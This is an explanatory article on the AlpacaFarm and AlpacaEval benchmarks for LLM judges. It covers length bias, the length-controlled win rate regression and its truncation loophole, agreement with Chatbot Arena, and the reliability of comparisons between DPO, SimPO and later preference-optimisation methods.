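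To check, the team ran the whole process twice. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 instructions with answers, then had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowd-workers and the simulated annotators each marked the better answer in every pair. The team then used different methods to train models on each set of labels. People judged the models trained on human labels, and simulated annotators judged those trained on simulated labels. Both scored the models by their win rate on 805 instructions against Davinci003, an OpenAI model about as good as the ones in the experiment.

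Of the 13 simulated annotators, five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, all with different prompts. One GPT-4 prompt favoured long answers and another favoured short ones. The team wanted the training labels to be inconsistent, as people's choices are, so they also flipped a quarter of them at random. When they took all the labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising as they optimised harder, and best-of-1024 sampling looked much better than PPO. Human feedback gave neither result. With both human feedback and the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell, which is the overoptimisation described earlier. A judge that agrees well with people on single pairs can therefore still produce a wrong ranking of algorithms if it also supplies the training labels.

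The table gives the win rates of the six models that the team trained and evaluated in both ways.

| Method | Simulated feedback (%) | Human feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples (the starting model) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |

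Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on the best-of-n samples, and Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer of each pair. PPO raised the human-judged win rate from 44.3% to 55.1%, and the simulated win rate by almost as much, from 36.7% to 46.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so PPO's lead over best-of-1024 could be due to chance in the simulation but is more convincing with human feedback.

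The two columns rank the methods in the same order, except that the two supervised models change places. Dubois, Li and colleagues measured the agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, and found 0.94 for these six models. Adding four models that the team had not trained (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the original LLaMA) raises it to 0.98. Yet the larger group has one more disagreement, because people preferred PPO to ChatGPT, while ChatGPT came out far ahead in the simulation. The correlation rose because models as far apart in quality as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA are easy to put in order.

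The best settings did not carry over as well as the ranking did. The team used a KL coefficient of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. The simulation also did not produce a good model for people to use. The PPO model trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time with human judges, slightly less often than the model it started from.

### From AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval 2

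The 805 instructions come from five public collections: 252 from the Self-Instruct test set, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. The team chose this mixture to resemble the requests people had typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. They couldn't publish those requests for privacy reasons, but they checked the mixture against 200 of them. Across 11 systems, win rates on the two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The instructions are mostly simple and short, averaging 165 characters according to EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks.

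AlpacaEval, also from 2023, turned this test into a public leaderboard. It kept the instructions and the Davinci003 baseline but replaced the 13 annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, since human-like inconsistency doesn't help when the only aim is to score finished models. It randomises the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour the first. It also raised the limit on answer length from 300 tokens to 2,000.

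According to AlpacaEval's documentation, this judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 69.2% of pairs, while a single human annotator agreed with the majority of the others on 65.7%. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with people on 62.2%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But the rule is much worse than the judge at ranking models. Over nine models, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with the human one, compared with 0.97 for the judge.

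Longer answers probably explain part of ChatGPT's large gain relative to PPO between AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the prompt limited ChatGPT to 1,000 characters, and human raters gave it a win rate of 52.9%, below PPO's 55.1%. Dubois, Li and colleagues report that on AlpacaEval, without this limit, ChatGPT reached 89% and the PPO model 44%. The judge and the baseline's answers had also changed, so length may not explain the whole difference.

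Strong models soon scored close to the maximum. GPT-4, for example, had a win rate of 95.3% against Davinci003. AlpacaEval 2 therefore used GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) as both the baseline and the judge. GPT-4's win rate against the new baseline was 23.6%.

The developers also changed how they turn judgements into a win rate. The first AlpacaEval counted each comparison as a win, a loss or a tie. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge replies with a single token that names the better answer, and the software averages the probabilities of the replies that favour the model. This makes the most difference in close contests. If the judge gives each of a model's answers a 0.55 probability of being better, AlpacaEval 2 gives the model a win rate of 55%, whereas counting the more probable winner each time would give it 100%. The developers were surprised to find that the single-token reply and the use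 of probabilities also made the judge less biased towards length.

The name "AlpacaEval 2" can refer to more than one score. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on combining improvements to DPO, treats AlpacaEval 2 and the length-controlled version as the same, while EvalScope's implementation reports only the raw win rate. Experimenters also choose how to sample the tested model's answers; *RainbowPO* used a temperature of 0.7 and allowed up to 4,096 new tokens. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the metric and these settings match.

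### What a request for detail does to the win rate

From early on, the AlpacaEval leaderboard included a caution that its judges might favour longer outputs. In their 2024 paper on length control, Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by running six models with the standard prompt, a prompt asking for as much detail as possible, and one asking for concise but complete answers. They used the same stored baseline answers throughout.

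GPT-4 Turbo, which by construction scores 50% against itself, fell to 22.9% with the concise prompt and rose to 64.3% with the detailed one. Changing one line of the prompt thus moved its win rate by 41 points. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, above Mixtral's 18.3% with the standard prompt.

This is a serious problem for comparing alignment algorithms, because they often make answers longer. Dubois, Li and colleagues found longer outputs after preference training with both human and simulated feedback. Their human annotators preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs, and their simulated annotators did so in 64%. An algorithm that fits such preferences more closely may therefore produce longer answers and achieve a higher win rate, even if the content is no better.

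Some of the effect of length is legitimate, since a detailed answer can be more useful than a short one. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncontrolled because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once the leaderboard existed, developers could tune their models for the score, and a model could gain from extra length well beyond the point where people would still value it.

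### Removing length with a regression

A model can affect the judge's preference directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. Length is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues aim to remove the indirect effect and keep the direct one.

They don't edit any answers or ask the judge again. Instead, they fit a logistic regression to the judgements that already exist. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the tested answer:

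$$q=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\Delta_x$ is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's length. The symbols $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are single numbers for each model's strength, not the weights of a network.

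The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. With only this term, the regression would predict the same probability for every instruction.

The length term divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences, so one unit is a typical variation for the model in question. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, then compresses large values. It is 0.76 for one unit, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three, so most of the effect comes from the first unit and length beyond the second adds little. This matches the expectation that additional text has diminishing returns. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect for this model, in log-odds.

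The function also preserves two useful properties of a win rate. It is zero when the lengths are equal, so a model compared with itself still scores 50%. It changes sign when the two answers swap places, so if model A beats model B 60% of the time, B beats A 40%. A correction that divided the win rate by the length of the answers would lose both properties.

The instruction term accounts for differences in how well instructions suit the baseline. The number $\gamma_x$ is an instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how strongly the tested model's results vary with that difficulty. Including this term reduces unexplained variation and makes the other estimates more precise.

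Dubois and colleagues first estimate $\gamma_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ fixed at one. They then keep those values and fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model, using cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting. Because the instruction difficulties stay fixed, adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

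The final step sets the length difference to zero. The length term disappears, and the length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains:

$$\mathrm{WR}^{\mathrm{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

In an invented example, the instruction is of average difficulty, so its instruction term is zero. The model term is −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the tested answer is one unit longer than the baseline's. The length term is $0.8\times\tanh(1)=0.61$, and the regression predicts a raw preference of $\sigma(-0.2+0.61)=\sigma(0.41)$, or 60%. Without the length term, the prediction is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45%, so the tested model appears to win because its answer is longer and would probably lose at equal length.

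If the tested answer were instead one unit shorter, the raw prediction would be 31%, and the corrected one would still be 45%. On an instruction that suited the tested model better, with an instruction term of 0.5, the longer answer would have a raw prediction of 71% and a corrected one of 57%. A benchmark of only the two instructions with longer answers would give a raw win rate of 66% and a length-controlled win rate of 51%.

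### A way to cheat the correction

A plain version of this regression creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer keeps a model's answers only where they are much better than the baseline's and of similar length, and cuts the rest to a few characters. The model now loses on nearly all instructions, but all its losing answers are very short. The regression therefore attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would nearly always win at equal length.

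Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's outputs. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which roughly reflected their quality, but the uncontrolled regression raised it to 25.9%. To limit this effect, they added a weak penalty on the length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. The penalty reduced the score to 12.2% and barely affected ordinary entries. That score is still more than three times the raw win rate, so the defence is partial.

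Truncation is an extreme case of a more common problem, in which the regression treats some real quality as an effect of length. A model may write more on the instructions it handles best, perhaps because it knows more about them, so its longer answers win more often. The opposite error can occur if a model's answers exceed the baseline's by a large and nearly constant amount, because the $\tanh$ is then close to 1 on every instruction. A bonus for length then has the same effect on the predictions as a better model, and the penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ shifts the estimate towards a better model. The method works best when a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's for reasons unrelated to quality.

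### How much the scores changed

In the verbosity experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the length correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The improvement varied across the six models. The table gives each model's win rate under the standard prompt and the gap, in percentage points, between its scores with the detailed and concise prompts.

| Tested model | Raw win rate (%) | Raw gap (points) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Length-controlled gap (points) |
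|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 50.0 | 41.4 | 50.0 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 10.9 | 23.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 13.8 | 30.2 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 25.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

Dubois and colleagues measure sensitivity to prompts as the standard deviation of the three scores relative to their level, which the correction reduced from 25% to 10%. For Mixtral, the correction removed nearly all of the variation. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between the concise and detailed prompts shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Corrected scores are higher for these models, so the same number of points is a smaller relative change. But published comparisons of algorithms usually quote differences in points, and changing the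 prompt can still move a length-controlled win rate by more than many of those differences. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that has to be brief may leave out something useful. The experiment can't separate this loss from leftover bias because no people judged the concise and detailed answers.

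The correction also changed the order of the leaderboard. An open Mistral model trained with DPO, using the best of 16 answers, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, almost six points above Claude 3 Opus. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 1,388 for Claude 3 Opus. After the correction, the open model scored 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus 40.4%. The open model fell eight places, as did a Yi model and a Mistral model trained with KTO, a relative of DPO. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places.

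Dubois and colleagues say that open models trained on preferences had the largest losses, and that this is consistent with such models having exploited the length bias. (In their published extract, a 13-billion-parameter model called Guanaco lost more places, but its score fell only from 3.5% to 3.0%, near the bottom of the table.) The developers need not have intended this. Human and simulated annotators both tend to prefer longer answers, so preference training can lengthen a model's answers even if nobody checks AlpacaEval until training is finished.

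There were also two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the mean of two win rates, one for instructions where the tested answer is longer and one for those where it is shorter. It becomes unstable when one group is small, and the truncation attack raised it by 40.8 points. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It did only slightly worse than the regression in the verbosity test, and truncation raised it by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. The team preferred the regression because its result is easy to interpret as a win rate at equal length, and because it did best on the other tests.

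That interpretation assumes that answers should be compared at equal length. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters, which is not necessarily the ideal length for a given request. The correction also doesn't remove other biases, including a judge's preference for answers from its own model.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

To check whether AlpacaEval 2 reflects what people prefer, Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. Across 38 models that appeared on both leaderboards, length control raised AlpacaEval 2's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

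For rankings without ties, Spearman correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) disagreement of 3.8 places, and 0.98 to one of 2.2 places. This is a clear improvement if it is real. The team tested it by bootstrapping, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, and obtained a p-value of 0.07. That is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison with MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, gave 0.06.

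The agreement also depends on which models are compared. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which proposes a rival benchmark, reports a correlation of only 0.82 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena across nine models. A correlation over so few models is very imprecise, so this doesn't refute the figure of 0.98, but it is a reason not to assume that figure holds for every set of models.

### Why 0.98 says little about two versions of one model

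The 38 models ranged from weak early systems to GPT-4 Turbo, and differences that large are easy to detect. Papers on alignment algorithms usually compare two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model that differ only in their training loss, and those are harder to tell apart.

Suppose each model's length-controlled win rate equals its true quality plus a model-specific error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which arises because the judge's preferences differ from people's. If true quality across a leaderboard has a standard deviation of 10 points, the Pearson correlation between score and quality is $\sqrt{100/104}$, or 0.98. The correlation falls to $\sqrt{4/8}$, or 0.71, among models whose quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, and to 0.45 when that standard deviation is 1 point. If two models truly differ by 2 points, the judge puts them in the wrong order about a quarter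 of the time. Adding more instructions to the benchmark won't reduce this error, because it comes from the judge's preferences and not from sampling.

The calculation may be too pessimistic for closely related models. Two versions of one model often share a style, and if the judge overrates both equally, the errors cancel in the comparison. But alignment algorithms change length, formatting and tone, where the judge's preferences may differ most from people's. The extent to which the errors cancel therefore has to be measured for the models being compared.

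Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested the general point with real models. They compared automatic rankings of 18 models with Chatbot Arena, then kept only the pairs whose Arena ratings were close. They excluded pairs with overlapping confidence intervals, so that human votes had settled the correct order of each remaining pair. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

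Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge as the pairs became closer. With AlpacaEval's instructions and GPT-4o as the judge, tau dropped by 0.25 for pairs about 40 rating points apart. Ignoring ties, this means that one more pair in every eight was put in the wrong order. A 40-point gap is not tiny, since on the usual Elo scale people prefer the better model about 56% of the time. The team says that comparing checkpoints fine-tuned from the same pretrained model is an important use of such benchmarks. Their experiment used separately released models and did not control for length, so it does not give an exact error rate for AlpacaEval 2 on two versions of one model. It does show that a benchmark can have a high correlation over a whole leaderboard and still be poor at telling closely ranked models apart.

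AlpacaEval's 805 instructions may also be too few to separate similar models. Its documentation reports that 150 instructions were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models on an early leaderboard, but those models differed widely in performance. If the paired standard error on 805 instructions is 1.8 points, as in the earlier example, a gap of 2 points would need about 2,500 instructions to reach significance, about three times as many as the benchmark has.

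AlpacaFarm's experiment was closer to the comparison researchers want, because its trained models all started from the same LLaMA model. But it included only six such models, used the older pool of judges, and limited answers to 300 tokens. Its high correlation therefore doesn't validate the GPT-4 Turbo judge for later comparisons of DPO variants.

The correlation with Chatbot Arena depends heavily on the judge. Using AlpacaEval's instructions and direct pairwise comparisons, Gao, Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.49 for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model of similar size to the Llama. The instructions also matter, since all 12 judges agreed better with Chatbot Arena on the harder prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

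This has become a practical concern because the original judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, is no longer available through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists two shutdown dates for the model, 26 March 2026 and 23 October 2026, but a user's reply to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* reports that it was already unavailable. The baseline's stored answers still exist, so researchers can run the benchmark with another judge. They would need to refit the instruction difficulties, which come from the old judge's preferences, and check the new judge against human votes before relying on the 0.98. New scores would not be directly comparable with those in papers from 2024 and 2025, so a fair comparison also requires running the older algorithms' answers through the new judge.

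## Ranking DPO variants by AlpacaEval 2, from 2024

Researchers soon began using AlpacaEval 2 to compare versions of a single model, although a correlation over a whole leaderboard is little evidence that it can do this well. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) did the most to spread the practice. It came out in May 2024, shortly after the length correction, and compared nine preference methods, including its own, on three chat benchmarks. Its results help to explain why the length-controlled win rate became the usual headline figure.

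On MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the nine methods gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost the same score, between 6.7 and 7.0. On AlpacaEval 2, the same nine models had length-controlled win rates from 26.9% to 44.7%. Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical requests with an older GPT-4 as the baseline, also separated the methods but did not correct for length. Contrastive preference optimisation, a relative of DPO whose answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, beat SimPO on Arena-Hard (22.6% to 21.0%) but lost on AlpacaEval 2 (23.8% to 32.1%) when both were used to train Mistral-7B-Instruct.

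### The standard recipe

Meng and colleagues encouraged others to adopt their set-ups for fairer comparisons, and later papers did. The experimenter has an open instruction-tuned model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, often Llama-3-8B-Instruct, write five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model scores the answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones become the preferred and rejected answers of a training pair. The experimenter then uses each algorithm to train a copy of the starting model on these pairs, usually for a single pass, and tests the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

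The first reward model in this role was PairRM. Meng and colleagues later tried ArmoRM, a stronger one, and the results improved significantly. They also ran a "Base" version of the recipe, fine-tuning a pretrained model on public chat data and then training it on the answers already in UltraFeedback. Every stage of that version is open to inspection, but its scores are much lower.

All of this takes little compute. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama in about 2.3 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma in three. The models, prompts and training code are public, so a small university group can train models with a new method and its main rivals within days.

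### SimPO's loss

SimPO changes two things in DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The loss replaces DPO's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model with the policy's average log-probability per token, so it doesn't use a reference model. It also adds a margin $\gamma$, by which the preferred answer's scaled average should exceed the rejected one's.

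For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues used $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1.4$. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.2 for the rejected one. The difference multiplied by $\beta$ is 0.5, which is 0.9 short of the margin $\gamma$, so the loss is 1.24. The pair reaches the margin when the averages differ by 0.56, so that a typical token of the preferred answer is about 1.75 times as probable as one of the rejected answer.

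The argument for using the average log-probability is that, unlike DPO's ratio, it is close to the quantity that guides a model's text generation. Among the training pairs that DPO's built-in reward ranked correctly, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected answer than for the preferred one.

Dividing the log-probability by length mattered most. A long answer has a low total log-probability because it has many tokens, so to rank a long preferred answer above a short rejected one by their totals, the model has to make long text more probable. Without the division, the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers. In the Base version with Mistral 7B, removing the division cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. Setting $\gamma$ to zero cut it only to 16.8%.

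SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four main set-ups, by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and beat the best of the eight competing methods by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Training a Gemma-2-9B model with SimPO and ArmoRM labels raised its score from 51.1% to 72.4%. Its rank in the human voting on Chatbot Arena also improved, from 36th to 25th, which put it ahead of every other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

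Of the other seven methods, only R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, ever beat plain DPO on the length-controlled win rate, and its largest lead was 2.3 points. The other six had each been introduced in a paper of their own, but they all lost to DPO once another team had tuned DPO.

### Later entrants and their margins

Papers that followed, RainbowPO among them, mostly took DPO or SimPO and added something. AlphaPO changes the shape of SimPO's reward. If $\bar p$ is an answer's typical token probability, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, SimPO's reward is $\beta\log\bar p$ and AlphaPO's is

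$$r_\alpha=\beta\,\frac{1-\bar p^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's reward. A positive $\alpha$ makes the reward steeper where the probability is low. With $\alpha=0.25$, raising $\bar p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds $1.13\beta$ to the reward, compared with $0.69\beta$ under SimPO. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about the same under both. In DPO and its relatives, the preferred answer's probability tends to fall along with the rejected one's. Gupta and colleagues wanted to control this tendency, and found that small positive values of $\alpha$ worked best.

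Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, address a different weakness. DPO's loss measures improvement relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability, the loss can fall while the policy still ranks that answer first. Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a margin that is larger for pairs to which the reference model gives low probability. They abbreviate it to CPO, also the usual abbreviation for the contrastive method above. They calculate that for 45.5% of the training pairs, even the best policy under the shared objective would still give the rejected answer a higher probability. Differences in length alone could produce roughly this figure, because the calculation uses total log-probabilities, which favour shorter answers.

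The table gives length-controlled win rates, with DPO and SimPO as each team ran them. The standard errors are for the raw win rate.

| New method and set-up | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | New method (%) | Lead over SimPO (points) | Standard error (points) | Mean length in characters, SimPO / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO, Mistral 7B, PairRM labels | 22.0 | 29.7 | 33.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2,330 / 2,097 |
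| AlphaPO, Llama 3 8B, PairRM labels | 39.2 | 42.1 | 45.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1,759 / 1,820 |
| AlphaPO, Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM labels | 47.2 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1,806 / 1,794 |
| AlphaPO, Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM labels | 67.8 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1,832 / 1,802 |
| Constrained method, Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM labels | 25.1 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 0.7 | not given | 1,810 / 1,879 |

Gupta and colleagues call their error figure a standard deviation over instructions, but a value that small can only be the standard error of the mean. If the length-controlled win rate is about as noisy, and two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a paired test requires a lead of more than about 2.8 points for significance. AlphaPO's two 3.3-point leads over SimPO are large enough, but its leads with ArmoRM labels are not. On Gemma, its raw win rate was 1.5 points lower than SimPO's. An unpaired test requires a lead of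 about 4 points, and all four of AlphaPO's leads over SimPO are smaller than that. Its leads over DPO, between 5.8 and 11.1 points, are significant under both tests.

The constrained method's 0.7-point lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 is well within the error, since a win rate near 25% has a standard error of up to 1.5 points by the binomial formula. Yang and colleagues have somewhat better evidence on Arena-Hard, where their method scored 32.6%, SimPO 30.0% and DPO 28.9%. Their method's 90% confidence interval lies just above DPO's but overlaps SimPO's.

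Changing the labels had a larger effect than most of these changes to the loss. With Llama, replacing PairRM with ArmoRM raised DPO's score from 39.2% to 47.2%, which is higher than the 45.4% AlphaPO scored with PairRM labels. Gupta and colleagues also used different training settings for the two datasets, so the labels may not account for the whole increase.

### One method at 51.7% and 25.9%

The table has two results for SimPO trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs labelled by the same reward model. SimPO scores 51.7% in the first paper and 25.9% in the second. The second paper's best method scores 26.6%, which would rank last in the first paper, twenty points behind DPO.

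The training data are an unlikely cause. Gupta and colleagues had Llama write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with ArmoRM. Yang and colleagues used a public dataset from the SimPO team, made in the same way. The sampled answers differ, but there is no sign that one set is much worse.

A better clue is the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any preference training, which Meng and colleagues report as 26.0% and Yang and colleagues as 13.5%. Neither team had trained the model yet, so their data and tuning can't explain the gap. It has to come from how they generated or judged the answers.

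By a rough calculation, differences in evaluation would explain nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two SimPO scores. In log-odds, the untrained model's two scores differ by 0.81 and SimPO's by 1.12. The calculation assumes that Gupta and colleagues, who give no score for the untrained model, would have got something near 26%. They probably would have, because they copied SimPO's sampling temperature for Llama and used the standard judge. It also assumes that the differences in evaluation shift trained and untrained models by the same amount in log-odds, which may not be true.

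The difference in evaluation is harder to identify. Yang and colleagues mention in an appendix that the original GPT-4 Turbo judge was no longer available and that they used GPT-4.1 for some additional experiments. This implies that GPT-4 Turbo scored their main results, in which case both papers used the same judge. The choice of judge might matter a lot, since the constrained method scored 26.6% in the main results and 34.0% under GPT-4.1 with the same margin setting. But its answers also averaged 1,879 characters in the main results and 1,702 in the GPT-4.1 experiment, so something besides the judge had changed.

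Decoding, the procedure for choosing each next token, is another possible cause. Gupta and colleagues sampled Llama's answers at a temperature of 0.9, while Yang and colleagues give no temperature in their main text. A different chat template, the markers that separate the user's request from the reply, could also lower every score, though neither paper shows that this happened.

Tuning may explain some of the rest. Gupta and colleagues ran SimPO on the ArmoRM-labelled pairs with $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$. The search range published in the SimPO paper stops at $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1.6$, although according to a footnote, a $\beta$ as large as 10 worked better in some set-ups, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues don't give the settings of the rival methods in their main text, but if they kept to the published range, their SimPO model may have scored lower than it could have.

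The two papers also disagree on the ranking. SimPO leads DPO by 4.5 points in the first paper and by 0.8 in the second, where DPO has the higher raw win rate. So subtracting a constant from one paper's scores would not make the two sets comparable.

Scores differ even when one team follows another's recipe closely. Gupta and colleagues repeated DPO and SimPO with PairRM labels on Mistral and Llama, at the same temperatures as the SimPO paper, and all four scores were lower than the published ones, by 1.1 to 4.8 points. On Llama, AlphaPO's 45.4% is 3.3 points above their own SimPO model but only 0.7 above the 44.7% in the SimPO paper. On Mistral, its lead is 3.3 points over their SimPO model and 0.9 over the published score. The comparison within one paper is the better estimate because the same people trained and evaluated both models, but it overstates the new method's advantage if their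 rerun of the older method scores too low.

### Comparisons within one paper

These comparisons have been fairly consistent in direction. SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all nine cases: four in the original paper, four in Gupta and colleagues' and one in Yang and colleagues'. The leads range from 0.8 to 7.8 points. The best argument for the recipe is that three teams with public data and modest hardware have used it to check whether SimPO beats DPO, and all found that it does, although the recipe doesn't establish what SimPO scores.

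The nine cases are not independent, since they share prompts, starting models and a benchmark. Gupta and colleagues also took their DPO settings from the SimPO team's code repository, so any weakness in the original tuning of DPO carries over. Part of SimPO's advantage also depends on the length correction. With Llama and PairRM labels, their SimPO and DPO models had raw win rates of 36.9% and 36.8%. SimPO's answers were about 7% shorter, and the correction increased its lead from 0.1 to 2.9 points.

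### Tuning budgets, decoding and selection

In an appendix to the QRPO paper, Matrenok and colleagues list several faults in how researchers run these comparisons. One is that the SimPO team tried four times as many combinations of settings for SimPO as for DPO. The published search ranges confirm this. Both methods had four learning rates, but DPO had three values of $\beta$, while SimPO had two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$, for a total of 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

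Luck alone would not turn this into a large advantage. If all runs were equally good and their scores had independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 points on average, much less than SimPO's lead. More attempts also didn't guarantee a good result, since SLiC-HF, a rival method, had 64 combinations and never beat DPO on the length-controlled win rate.

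The greater risk is that the search for DPO's best $\beta$ stopped too early. All four DPO models in the AlphaPO paper use $\beta=0.01$, the smallest of the three values in the SimPO team's published search. When the best setting lies at the edge of the range, a value beyond the edge may be better still. The SimPO team (Meng and colleagues) also observed that a smaller $\beta$ could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score for the Base version of Mistral. We can't tell from these papers how much DPO would gain from a wider search. The SimPO team did warn that earlier work had underestimated the importance of tuning the older methods, and they tuned all eight methods they compared with SimPO.

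Later methods start with an advantage in tuning. AlphaPO includes SimPO as the case $\alpha=0$, and the constrained method includes DPO as the case where the margin is zero. If both methods are searched equally carefully, the newer one can at least match the older one on the tuning data, and its extra setting gives it more chances to score higher by luck. Gupta and colleagues started from the best known settings for SimPO and searched one setting at a time, so AlphaPO benefited from SimPO's search as well as its own.

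Matrenok and colleagues also object that AlpacaEval does not fix the decoding settings. Meng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for the Base version of Mistral, 0.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.9 for both versions of Llama. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, which adds both variety and mistakes.

Using one temperature for every method in a paper makes the comparison fairer, but not perfectly fair. Preference training can make a policy's token probabilities more or less concentrated, so the best temperature may differ between algorithms. In the Base version with Llama, Meng and colleagues tried five temperatures with DPO and used the best one for every method, which would have favoured DPO, if anything.

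The last complaint is that researchers train dozens of models per algorithm and often don't say how they chose the one they report. Choosing it by its AlpacaEval 2 score inflates the published figure. Gupta and colleagues describe this as normal practice for SimPO, whose users tune its settings and choose the final model to raise the win rate on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2. Their own detailed results are for the "best run" of each method.

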